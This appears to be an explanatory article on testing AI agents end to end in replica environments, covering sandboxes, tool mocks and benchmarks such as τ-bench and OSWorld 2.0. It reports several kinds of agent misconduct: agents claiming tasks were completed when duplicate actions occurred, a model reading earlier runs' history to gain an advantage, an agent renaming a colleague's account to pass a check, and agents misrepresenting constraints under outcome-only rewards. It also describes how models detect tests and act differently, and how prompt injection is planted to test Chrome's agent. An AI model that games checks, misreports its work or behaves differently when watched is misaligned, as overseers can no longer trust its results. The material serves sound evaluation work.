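# End-to-End Testing of AI Agents in Realistic Replicas of Their Deployment Environment

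## What it means to test an agent end to end in a replica

End-to-end testing of an AI agent means running the whole agent on a complete task in a copy of the setting where it will work, then checking what changed in the copy. Developers do this before they give the agent access to real customers, files or money. The practice comes from software engineering, but language models complicate it because the model's output determines which steps the agent takes, and those steps may differ each time the agent receives the same request.

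### Agents and their parts

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. The model only writes a request to use the tool. The software around the model, called the agent harness, carries out the request and also supplies the model's memory and system prompt (the standing instructions for the job). Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

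State is the condition, at a given moment, of everything the agent's tools can read or change, including database rows, files, sent messages and account balances. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. The agent's claims in a trajectory may not match the state. For example, a run may end with the agent telling a customer that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

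A component test exercises one part alone. The smallest kind is the unit test, which Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes as a check on a separable piece of software that ignores the larger system around it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives sample tests for several such pieces of an agent, including whether the memory returns what was just written to it and whether one user can reach another user's data. Developers can also test the model alone by feeding it fixed inputs and reading its answers. The results can inform an evaluation of the agent, but according to *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) they cannot establish how every agent that uses the model will behave.

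*Hermetic Servers* (Narla and Salas, 2012) defines an end-to-end test of a web application as one that exercises every server between a user's request and the response. For an agent, the test runs from the user's message through the model, the harness and the tools to the systems behind the tools. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

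### A refund paid twice

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A customer has paid €80 for several items and returns one that cost €30. The agent should look up the order, apply the shop's policy, ask the payment provider to refund €30, record the refund in the shop's database and email the customer.

The developers test each part, and each part passes. In deployment, the payment provider carries out the €30 refund, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. The agent receives a timeout error and tries again. The provider refunds another €30, and this reply arrives. The agent records one refund, sends one email and reports that the job is complete, although the customer has received €60.

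Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering post from the payments company Stripe, lists the ways such a call can fail: the connection may never open, the call may break off midway, or the call may succeed but the reply get lost. The caller often cannot tell whether the operation took effect. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller sends with the request and repeats with any retry, but the shop's refund tool doesn't send one. As Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains, the server saves its first response for each key and returns it for any later request with the same key.

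Some providers also limit total refunds. According to *API idempotency*, from the documentation of Adyen, another payments company, refunds cannot by default exceed the amount that the merchant collected. That limit would stop a repeated refund of the full €80, but not a repeated partial refund of €30, because the total would be only €60.

The table sets out which tests the faulty agent would pass.

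| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Order and policy supplied as text | Pass: the model answers €30 |
| Database call alone | One refund to record | Pass: one correct row |
| Email call alone | One message to send | Pass: one message |
| Payment call alone | A stand-in that always replies "success" | Pass: correct amount and account |
| Whole agent | Every service replies normally | Pass: one refund |
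| Whole agent | Timeout before the provider makes the refund | Pass: the retry makes the only refund |
| Whole agent | Timeout after the provider makes the refund | Fail: two refunds |

Only the last test reveals the fault, and only if the developers check the payment provider's ledger. The second refund appears nowhere else, since the shop's database, the email and the agent's closing report all show just one. A loosely written check would miss it even in the ledger. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test checks that a refund has the status "processed" and that the refund call stays under a cap of 100. Two refunds of €30 would satisfy both conditions, so the check has to count the refunds.

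*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. It used a sandbox of six simulated services, interrupted agents' actions in controlled ways and compared each run with a ledger of what had taken effect. When only the reply was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Across all the models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

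These figures do not measure how often a refund agent would pay twice, since repeating a refund in Li's billing service has no further effect. But they suggest that a current frontier model would probably check the payment record before retrying, so the more likely causes of the double refund are a weaker model, a request that completes late, or the harness. Many software clients retry failed calls automatically, without showing the retries to the model. When Li added retries of this kind, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, a problem that testing the model alone could not have found.

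*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) makes the same point by replaying 96 captured model responses through several versions of the surrounding software and forcing crashes at chosen moments. In 200 pairs of a crash and a later replay, the version with full safeguards repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Since every version received the same responses, the difference came entirely from the software. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one implementation on constructed cases. It shows that such a gap can exist, but not how common it is in commercial products.

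Developers still need component tests. An end-to-end run can take hours, and *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, points out that a failure does not identify the component that caused it. After the double refund appears, the developers need narrower tests to find out whether the model or the harness sent the second request.

### What a replica contains

A replica is a copy or simulation of the setting in which the agent will work, including its data, tools, users and other agents. For the refund agent it would need the following parts:

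- Starting data: orders, customers, past messages and the refund policy. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the starting state and the tool interfaces as part of the test's input, alongside the written task.
- Tools with the same names, parameters, permissions and error messages as the real ones. If the real payment service accepts idempotency keys, the copy must honour them too.
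- A network that can fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes that several widely used agent benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld and τ-bench, do not control the type or persistence of faults. *DuMateBench* (2026) is an exception: its environment produces lost packets, blocked connections and tool timeouts on a set schedule.
- A clock. In one of Li's scenarios, an interrupted request takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sends it. An agent that checks after 30 seconds finds nothing and may wrongly conclude that it should try again.
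- Users. A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the person whom the agent serves, can make the request, answer questions and change its mind.
- Other agents that share the work, such as one that screens refunds for fraud.

The sandbox, as distinct from the replica, is the isolated computing environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside the test. An empty sandbox is secure but doesn't resemble a workplace. A detailed replica can still move real money if it has a working connection to the real payment provider.

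### The test cycle

To set up a test, the developers load a fixed copy of the data, in which the €80 order exists and has not been refunded, and schedule the timeout. They also need to give the agent the same harness and settings it will have in deployment, because changing these would mean testing a different agent.

During the run, the simulated user asks for the refund and the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps. Software outside the agent's control records the trajectory.

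End-state grading scores a run by the state of the replica afterward, not by what the agent says it did. For the refund agent, a short program would check that the payment ledger holds exactly one refund of €30, that the customer has received one email and that no other order has changed. The ledger should list every event, not only the final balance. Li warns that a grader that checks only the final state will miss a duplicate refund that the agent later reversed, even though the customer's account held the extra payment for a time.

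Developers could instead compare the agent's steps with a reference sequence. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes this method as precise but brittle, because an agent that reaches the right result by another valid route fails. The steps are more useful after grading, when someone needs to understand why a run went wrong. They also matter when an agent can break a rule on the way to a correct result. For example, if an agent reads another customer's file before issuing a correct refund, the final balance will not show it.

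After grading, the developers reset the replica so that nothing carries over to the next run. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs. Leftover refunds in a payment ledger could instead make a correct run look like a failure.

Then the developers repeat the test, since one pass reveals little about an agent whose behaviour varies. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, it succeeds on all of *k* runs with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row. For a refund agent that serves thousands of customers, consistency matters more than whether it can succeed once. The developers should also vary the conditions between runs. *AI Assurance* recommends a separate scenario for each kind of failure and for each way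 the agent should recover, whether by retrying, asking for clarification or stopping cleanly.

### Rehearsal before real access

Testing an agent end to end in a replica is like a rehearsal. The agent does its whole intended job, with its real instructions and working copies of its tools, before anyone gives it credentials for the real systems. The developers can then correct the agent, narrow its permissions or decide not to deploy it.

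Software teams have long tested new code in a staging environment, a copy of the live system, before releasing it. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, Graves traces the company's end-to-end tests back to 2001, when the AdWords team built one for its advertising product. By about 2002, Gmail's engineers had a script that started a complete local version of the service, with invented users and mail. As more engineers share a staging environment, their tests interfere with one another, so Google's teams also use isolated copies. Testing in the live system doesn't require a copy, but the new code is already in place by then, so the test cannot block its release.

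Graves also reports that configuration changes, rather than code changes, are the leading cause of major outages at Google. Agents have a lot of configuration, including the system prompt, the list of tools and the permissions attached to each tool. A test with a simplified prompt or broader permissions would leave the real configuration untested.

The analogy with staging has limits. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that when an application is not fully deployed, it is hard to tell an end-to-end test from a test of a few connected parts. This is even harder with agents because they choose their own steps. A conventional refund program follows the routes its programmers wrote, but an agent may search old emails or write to a colleague, and a replica without the mailbox cannot show what the agent would have done there.

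### Fidelity, repeatability and containment

Developers want a replica to have fidelity, repeatability and containment. Fidelity is how closely the replica matches the real setting in the respects that affect the agent's behaviour. Repeatability means that developers can start every run from the same conditions, so that a change in the result comes from the agent rather than its surroundings. Containment means that nothing the agent does reaches a real person or system.

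It is difficult to achieve all three fully at once. A connection to the real payment provider would offer the highest fidelity, but a mistake would cost money and the provider's behaviour could change from one day to the next. A simple stand-in is safe and consistent, but it may never lose a reply as the real provider might. Graves observes that isolation and fidelity are often in direct conflict in conventional software too. Google cannot run multiple copies of everything, so it runs some parts of a system afresh and connects them to shared services.

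Small inaccuracies also accumulate. If a replica has *n* stand-ins and each behaves correctly with independent probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For four stand-ins that are each right 95% of the time, that is about 81%. Real errors are rarely independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why a replica can mislead even when each part is plausible. The methods of building replicas are largely ways to manage these compromises.

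Tests in a high-fidelity replica can still have poor coverage, meaning they include too little of what the agent will meet in deployment. Even with an exact copy of the payment service, the tests won't catch an agent that issues a refund twice when a call is slow or fails if every call they include succeeds at once.

Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that its current task is a test, whether or not it says so. Such a model may act more carefully in the replica than it would in deployment, in which case the test would overstate how safe the agent is.

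Anthropic cautions that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real patterns of use. A passing result matters to the shop only if the agent then treats real customers the same way. Finding out whether behaviour in a replica predicts behaviour in deployment requires comparing what agents do in tests with what they do with real users, data and systems, however realistic the replica is.

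## How replicas are built and kept separate from the real world

Most public information about how replicas work comes from the people who build them. Their technical reports are good evidence of what a team can build, and some disclose faults that an outsider would not have found. But the reports rarely measure whether an agent's results in the replica predict its behaviour in deployment. For example, *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support service at Uber and claims that the simulation's design keeps evaluations representative of real operating conditions, but it does not compare the simulation with Uber's live service.

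Two reports from late 2026 give enough detail to follow a test step by step. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a substitute web that the company uses to test the agent in its Chrome browser. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give agents real server software to configure, then rebuild each agent's work from scratch before grading it.

### Mirror Dimension

Chrome's auto browse mode lets an agent visit websites, click through pages and fill in forms for the user. Google's engineers keep the agent off the public web during tests because the web changes constantly and an agent with unrestricted access could do harm. In November 2026 they described Mirror Dimension, which replaces the public web in these tests.

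In one of their example tasks, the user asks the agent to download the latest episode of a podcast from YouTube. The user doesn't give a web address, so the agent has to work out where to go. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent opens www.youtube.com in a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window. This copy runs inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the host computer's operating system.
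2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the public internet and passes it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real website.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for the address. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and Chrome would normally block this connection because attackers intercept traffic in the same way.
4. Chrome accepts the certificate because the engineers have installed their own root certificate authority, the source of trust for other certificates, in the sandboxed browser. Ordinary copies of Chrome do not trust it.
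5. The proxy sends back a synthetic version of the site, and the agent continues with its task.

Every run starts from the same clean state.

Google needed hundreds of interactive pages for this, too many to write by hand. An engineer describes the user journeys to test, and a group of agents produces the sites. A research agent writes the specification, which for an online shop might include product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then test the site in a browser by clicking and typing, and report problems for the builder to fix. They check again after each change because a fix can introduce a new fault, as one does in Google's demonstration.

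The critics test whether forms reject invalid input, the code runs without errors, the layout works on different screens and the accessibility labels are correct. A synthetic shop could pass all these checks without closely resembling any real shop. It might even be easier to use, since real sites have unfixed faults.

The engineers also use Mirror Dimension to test resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make the agent do something the user didn't request. Because Google controls the server, it can plant these instructions in text, images or accessibility labels at any step of a task. The planted instructions test the safeguards that Google describes in a separate post on Chrome's security. The safeguards include a second model that vets the agent's actions without seeing untrusted page content, limits on which sites the agent may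 interact with, and user confirmation of critical steps.

According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), an engineer can write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer. The second figure does not measure how much the variants differ from one another or how closely they resemble the attacks that users will face.

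### Design choices against evaluation awareness

Google made several of these choices so that the agent would not recognise the test. The synthetic sites use real addresses because hosting them all under one test domain would have revealed their purpose. Instructing the agent to visit a sandbox address also revealed this in Google's own testing. The certificates prevent security warnings that would otherwise appear on every page.

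The sites are interactive and keep track of what the visitor has done, because agents often detected static or half-finished pages. The engineers originally specified which attack to use in the page address, but Mediasat reports that models often identified the test from it. They now put an identifier in a header of the browser's request, and the server inserts the malicious content, so the address looks normal.

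*WARP*, a paper on safety tests for browser agents, independently supports Google's concern. It reports that, on an existing benchmark, the measured success rate of attacks fell by 10.9 percentage points when researchers added an explicit sign that the agent was being evaluated, but did not fall when they made an unrelated addition of the same length.

### FDE-Bench

The agents in FDE-Bench instead receive an application's code and must turn it into a running service, or repair a badly configured one. In one of the 136 tasks, a depot needs an inventory service, a parts database and a monitoring program, and the agent writes the configuration files that make the three work together. Among other requirements, a part that a user adds must still be in the database after the database's container, the isolated package in which it runs, is replaced.

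Each episode, meaning one agent's attempt at one task, runs in a new container on an internal network. The agent can run commands, read and write files, and submit its work. It has 35 to 55 tool calls, depending on the task, and 20 to 35 minutes.

The agent's outbound traffic passes through a proxy that logs every request. The proxy allows connections only to registries of container images, operating-system packages and programming libraries, which the agent needs for its work. An audit of past runs found that agents had reached PyPI, the main registry of Python libraries, and that the proxy had blocked requests to GitHub.

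After the agent submits, the grading software does the following:

1. It collects only the types of file that the task lists in advance, such as container recipes and monitoring settings.
2. It destroys the environment in which the agent worked.
3. It adds the collected files to an untouched copy of the original materials and builds the whole service again in a new sandbox.
4. It runs checks that the agent has never seen.

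Ding and colleagues also write this rule as an equation, *s*(*w*) = *s*(Π(*w*)), where *s* is the score, *w* is the agent's workspace at submission, and Π(*w*) is the listed files within it. Two workspaces with the same listed files should therefore receive the same score, whatever else the agents did.

### What the rebuild prevents

An agent that cannot get the parts database to start from its configuration files might start it by hand instead. A grader that inspected the running system would pass it, but the database would not start for a customer who installed the same files. The rebuild exposes this fault before the files reach a customer. It also catches an agent that enters a password into a running service without providing for it in the configuration.

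The rebuild discards any edits to the application's own code, so an agent cannot pass by changing the program to suit the checks. Discarding those edits is fair because the agent knows from the task description that the grader will redeploy its work in a fresh environment.

This method suits agents whose output is a set of files. It would not work for the refund agent, which changes a payment ledger, because rebuilding from clean data would erase the refund that the grader needs to inspect.

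A rebuild can also introduce errors. In one task, the instructions mentioned building and deploying the service but not that the grader would first pull the finished image from a registry. Two Claude models failed at this stage. Six of the seven models in the main comparison passed it, so Ding and colleagues kept the task and disclosed the defect.

A more serious problem during development was a leak from the grader to the agent. An audit found that early task specifications repeated 58 of 61 values from the hidden checks, and a simple script that copied the specification solved the pilot tasks. Ding and colleagues discarded those results. Before releasing a task, they now confirm that a reference solution passes and that three trivial strategies fail: submitting the files unchanged, copying the specification, and running a generic program that only answers requests.

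They also state that their results do not transfer to live systems that several customers share, with real traffic, real credentials and a company's procedures for approving changes.

### Four ways to supply a tool

The replica has to answer each of the agent's tool calls. Developers can run the real tool on copied data, write a mock (a simple program that imitates the tool), play back recorded responses, or use a tool simulator, which is a language model that writes the result the tool would have returned.

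| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool on copied data | Heavy use of hardware | Good with fixed versions, but sensitive to machine load | Timing and traffic differ from the live system |
| Hand-written mock | Programming time for each tool, then cheap to run | Very high | Missing behaviour, especially unusual errors |
| Recorded responses | Access to the real tool while recording, then cheap to run | High for calls on record | No valid answer to a new call, or an outdated one |
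| Tool simulator | Little programming, but a model call for every response | Lowest, since answers can vary | Plausible results that are false or contradict earlier ones |

FDE-Bench runs real container software and databases on applications written for the benchmark. Much of the work ran on a server with 192 processor cores and 503 GB of memory, while the model fees for a rerun of some 225 episodes were only about $28. Under stable conditions, 67 rebuilds of reference solutions, covering 30 tasks, gave matching outcomes for each task. But two validation runs failed when the machine was short of memory and passed when it was idle. Outside suppliers can also change the software that a task downloads, so the team reruns the reference solutions before an evaluation to check for changes.

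An online shop could use this method for its own order database but not for the payment provider's system, which it cannot copy.

Arora and colleagues built mock tools that share a record of orders and customers. When the agent issues a refund, the mock also updates the order's status and adds a note to the support ticket. Some scenarios include deliberate failures, missing data and ambiguous replies.

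A mock can reproduce only the behaviour its author knows about. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded mocks of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, with 50 records of real use, half of them failed calls. For each record, the researchers reconstructed the data as it was before the call, so that any difference in the response came from the tool's logic. Mocks written from documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. Mocks based on the real tools' observed behaviour reproduced the codes and the structure of the responses. This could matter a great deal for the refund agent, because the error message may determine whether it tries the payment again.

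**Recorded responses.** *Firefly* (2026) stores the results of calls to real services and searches them each time the agent makes a call. If a stored call means the same thing as the new one, the agent receives the original result. If only a minor detail differs, such as the file format, a language model adapts the stored result. If the call is substantially different, the agent receives an error. Of the responses that reached agents, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones.

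That error may be unfair to the agent, since the real service might have answered the same call. Recorded data, such as a weather report or share price, can also soon go out of date. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced live web access with fixed snapshots and found that scores depended substantially on what evidence the agent could reach and how the replica presented it. They caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of changes on the web.

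Recordings also work better for actions that read data than for actions that change it. If the refund agent pays €30 and then looks up the order, a response recorded before the payment will show no refund. The agent may reasonably pay again, and the test will count this as the agent's error even though the replica caused it.

**Tool simulators.** The simulator in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) receives a description of the tool, its input format and the agent's call. The simulator in *SynthTools* (2025) also receives a description of the current state, without which it would have to guess what earlier calls had changed. It checks the call for mistakes, then writes a response consistent with that state. A second language model screens out error-prone tools, although it may miss the same errors as the simulator. The researchers also checked a sample of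 responses by hand.

Some researchers test the simulator before they rely on it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives it a starting state and an action, then checks its predicted state against an answer computed by a program. This check would catch a simulator that writes a convincing refund confirmation but gets the new balance wrong. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares simulated responses with real ones for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier calls and handling of cases such as empty results.

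The format an agent uses to call its tools can affect its score, whichever method developers choose. When Zhu and colleagues moved a database test from a text format to structured tool calls, one older model's score rose by 26.6 percentage points, largely because the software made fewer errors parsing its requests.

Developers can combine the methods in one replica. For the refund agent, they could sensibly run the shop's real database software with copied orders, add a mock payment provider that can lose replies and honours idempotency keys, and use a simulator only for minor tools where a wrong answer would do little damage.

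### The layers of a sandbox

Builders separate the agent from the real world at several layers, so that a mistake in one need not lead to harm.

The computing layer isolates the agent's programs from the host machine. Mirror Dimension uses gVisor for this, and FDE-Bench uses containers. The software that manages FDE-Bench's containers has elevated privileges on the host, and Ding and colleagues warn that their design guards against accidental and opportunistic access but not a determined attack. Developers who expect an agent to attempt such an attack would need stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine.

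The agent works on a copy of the environment's files. In UniACE, each task gets its own instance of the stored environment, and all changes stay in that instance, so the original is ready for the next run. Hidden checks and reference solutions should be kept where the agent cannot read them.

The network layer may block all outside traffic, as in Mirror Dimension, or allow traffic to a short list of destinations, as in FDE-Bench. Tests with wider access have caused real harm. C5N's *Google creó una Internet paralela* reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, although Google has not directly linked that incident to Mirror Dimension. FDE-Bench restricted the agent's traffic, but its grader had open internet access while it built images from the agent's files. Teams that copy the design should restrict both, because the grader runs what the agent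 wrote.

The credentials layer limits the damage if the network layer fails. FDE-Bench contains no real passwords, access tokens or external services. The refund replica should likewise use an invented payment key that only the mock provider accepts. The real provider would then refuse any request that reached it, and no money would move.

The last layer is logging. Uber's system logs each model call, tool call and state change as a separate event. It also compares the number of records at the end of a run with the number at the start, which would reveal an extra refund.

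Logs of what the agent said are just as necessary. Arora and colleagues report that when they rewarded outcomes alone, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded episodes. This figure is hard to assess because their case study, which they cite for the details, does not contain them.

### Separating one run from another

Developers often run many tests at once to save time, so they have to keep simultaneous runs apart as well as reset the replica between runs. Uber's system creates a new container for every run and removes it afterward.

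FDE-Bench shares more of its hardware. For its main server runs, the team divided the grading among 12 small clusters, each running container-management software, and allowed at most two episodes on a cluster at a time. Each episode had its own namespace, a separate area where its service names could not clash with those of another run. The grader rejected submissions that tried to create objects elsewhere in the cluster, and deleted the namespace when it finished. The operating system assigned temporary network ports for the checks. In the first version of the results, a port collision had invalidated one episode, which the team had to rerun.

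Namespaces do not stop runs from competing for memory and processor time. An agent's service might fail a timed check only because another test has slowed the machine. FDE-Bench reduces this risk by checking that a service stays healthy over a period instead of at a single instant. After the memory failures, its developers concluded that timed checks need a dedicated machine.

### Checking the boundary before a run

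A sandbox may not isolate an agent as its builders intended. An audit of an early version of FDE-Bench found that processes on the agent's side could reach the grader's Docker socket, which programs use to control the grader's containers. This would have undermined the separation between the agent and the software that scored it. The developers replaced the configuration and added automated checks of the isolation in a running sandbox.

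They run these probes against every release of the benchmark. Teams that change network rules or permissions more often should repeat the probes before each batch of runs, because a small change can reopen a connection.

For the refund agent, the developers could run a short script from inside the agent's container. The script's request to the mock payment provider should succeed, and its request to a harmless outside address that the developers control should fail and appear in the proxy's log. The script should also confirm that the payment key is the invented one, that the order database contains the €80 purchase and that the ledger contains no refunds. The successful request is as important as the blocked one, because a broken network would also block the outside address, and the agent would then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to handle refunds.

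## Benchmark experiments in fixed replicas

A benchmark gives many agents the same tasks in the same replica and scores them by the same rules. The best-known ones use replicas of a customer-service desk, a set of websites, an office or a computer desktop. Their scores quickly become outdated, and several of the results below come from models that developers have since replaced.

### Customer service

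The benchmark closest to the refund agent is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A simulated user plays the customer. According to *CAST* (2026), the shop contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's 15 tools can change the data.

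The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that a correct run would have produced. It also checks that the agent told the customer any essential information, such as a price (*Counsel*, 2026). The comparison works because the developers wrote each task to have a single correct outcome under the policy. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 115 such tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. Real requests often have more than one acceptable outcome. For example, a customer might be equally happy with a refund or a replacement.

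In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks.

A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 tasks at a telephone company, where the customer has tools too. The agent cannot change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to guide the customer through the change. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes how either party can alter the shared state, so the agent may have to check what the customer actually did. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release also includes tests of voice and banking knowledge. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds a telehealth service. All of these benchmarks assume that a language model can imitate the customer, which other researchers have tested by putting people in that role.

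### Success on every run

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for reliability testing because customer service naturally produces the failures that matter, including wrong information, policy violations and unfinished transactions. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts.

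If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is above 99.99% for the same agent and eight runs. A programmer who can generate eight drafts and keep the best one may care about pass@k, but the online shop cannot make several attempts at a refund and keep the best.

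Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and with so few runs that shortcut overestimates on average. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

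Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task has a pass^8 of 17%, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because its developers can find the tasks it fails and send those to a person.

Real agents fall between these extremes. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, for a benchmark of in-car assistants, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 67% on single runs and 58% on pass^3. If every task had been equally hard for the model, its pass^3 score would have been about 30%, so most of its failures must have recurred on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on single runs, at 68%, but lower on pass^3, at 53%. Choosing between them by single-run score would therefore have favored the less consistent model.

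### Websites

WebArena, released in 2023, set the pattern for many later replicas. Its developers ran open-source web software on their own servers. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) criticised WebArena because some of its tasks had ambiguous or artificial goals and agents could exploit shortcuts that real sites don't offer.

REAL consists of 11 imitations of popular sites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, with 112 tasks. Prices, dates and availability never change. Each site records the visitor's actions in the browser's storage, and the grader checks whether the changes in this record over the run match the values the task requires. When a task only requires finding information, a language model checks the answer against a rubric. Researchers can switch on faults, such as a ride service that cannot find a driver.

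The best model in the main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks, while people given at most three minutes per task completed 96.42%. In one typical failure, an agent that had to buy two items put only one in the cart and checked out, because it relied on a mistaken account of its own actions instead of checking the cart.

Garg and colleagues removed from REAL's replicas both logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. Either could stop an agent on a real site before it started the task, so an agent with a perfect score on REAL could still fail similar tasks on the web.

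Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes WebArena's tasks as mostly short and narrow, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 has reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, another set of short tasks. REAL's 41% comes from a much older model, so it does not establish a limit for current agents.

### An office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) copies the code repository, shared files, task tracker and chat of a small software company. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a job and responsibilities. The agent may have to message them for information missing from its instructions. The 175 tasks include programming, recruitment, project management and finance.

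Each task has several checkpoints, such as copying a repository or contacting the right manager. Short programs check most of them, and a language model judges those that are harder to define. In results from 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks at an average cost of about $4 per task. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work that many people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had concentrated on coding, which has far more public training data.

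One agent could not find the person it needed in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. The agent would have passed a check that tested only whether a message was sent to someone with that name. In a real company, it would have tampered with an employee's account.

The replica leaves out much of office life. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) points out that it covers finance only briefly. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to test human professionals on the same tasks, and they wrote most of the tasks from their own knowledge of such work.

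Another limitation is that every task starts afresh. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), the tasks share software but are not set in one continuing company with a history of past operations. An agent never has to deal with a mistake it made the day before. *WorkWorlds* instead first builds a company with dated versions, then sets tasks within it.

### Desktop work

The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The benchmark has 108 tasks on a working desktop, with 31 websites that the researchers host themselves.

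In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and gets the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. If the records conflict, the agent should ask the simulated user before submitting.

The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs make most of these checks, while a language model's judgements account for about 12% of the total score. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the June 2026 paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full at about $72 each. Results were worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

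Agents often handled individual steps well but forgot a constraint, missed a message or guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

For some tasks, the researchers also checked for side effects. One agent published a code project as requested but exposed a secret access key stored in it. Another noticed that the disk was nearly full but still downloaded enough audio to fill it.

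About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. This makes the tasks more realistic than invented puzzles, but not necessarily representative of what people do at their computers.

### Full completion and partial credit

Many benchmarks publish two scores for the same runs, and these can give very different impressions.

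| Benchmark and agent | Tasks completed in full | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The last row comes from Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard for 122 professional tasks in which agents may use command lines and files as well as graphical programs. Even with this choice of tools, the leading agent finished fewer than half of the tasks.

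The partial scores in the table are not comparable across benchmarks. TheAgentCompany bases half of the credit on the share of points earned and gives the other half only for finishing the task, so an agent that earns 80% of the points but does not finish receives 40%. OSWorld 2.0 has no such penalty and averages the checkpoint scores.

Later results on OSWorld 2.0 also need careful interpretation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports scores for Qwen-CUA-Max that come from the model's own developers, and the model's lead of 0.6 percentage points in full completion is less than one task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets the agent run shell commands, whereas the main agents in the original comparison typically worked through the graphical interface. It also replaces the model that acts as judge and simulated user. A higher partial score could therefore come from the tools or the judge, and would not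 show that the underlying model had improved.

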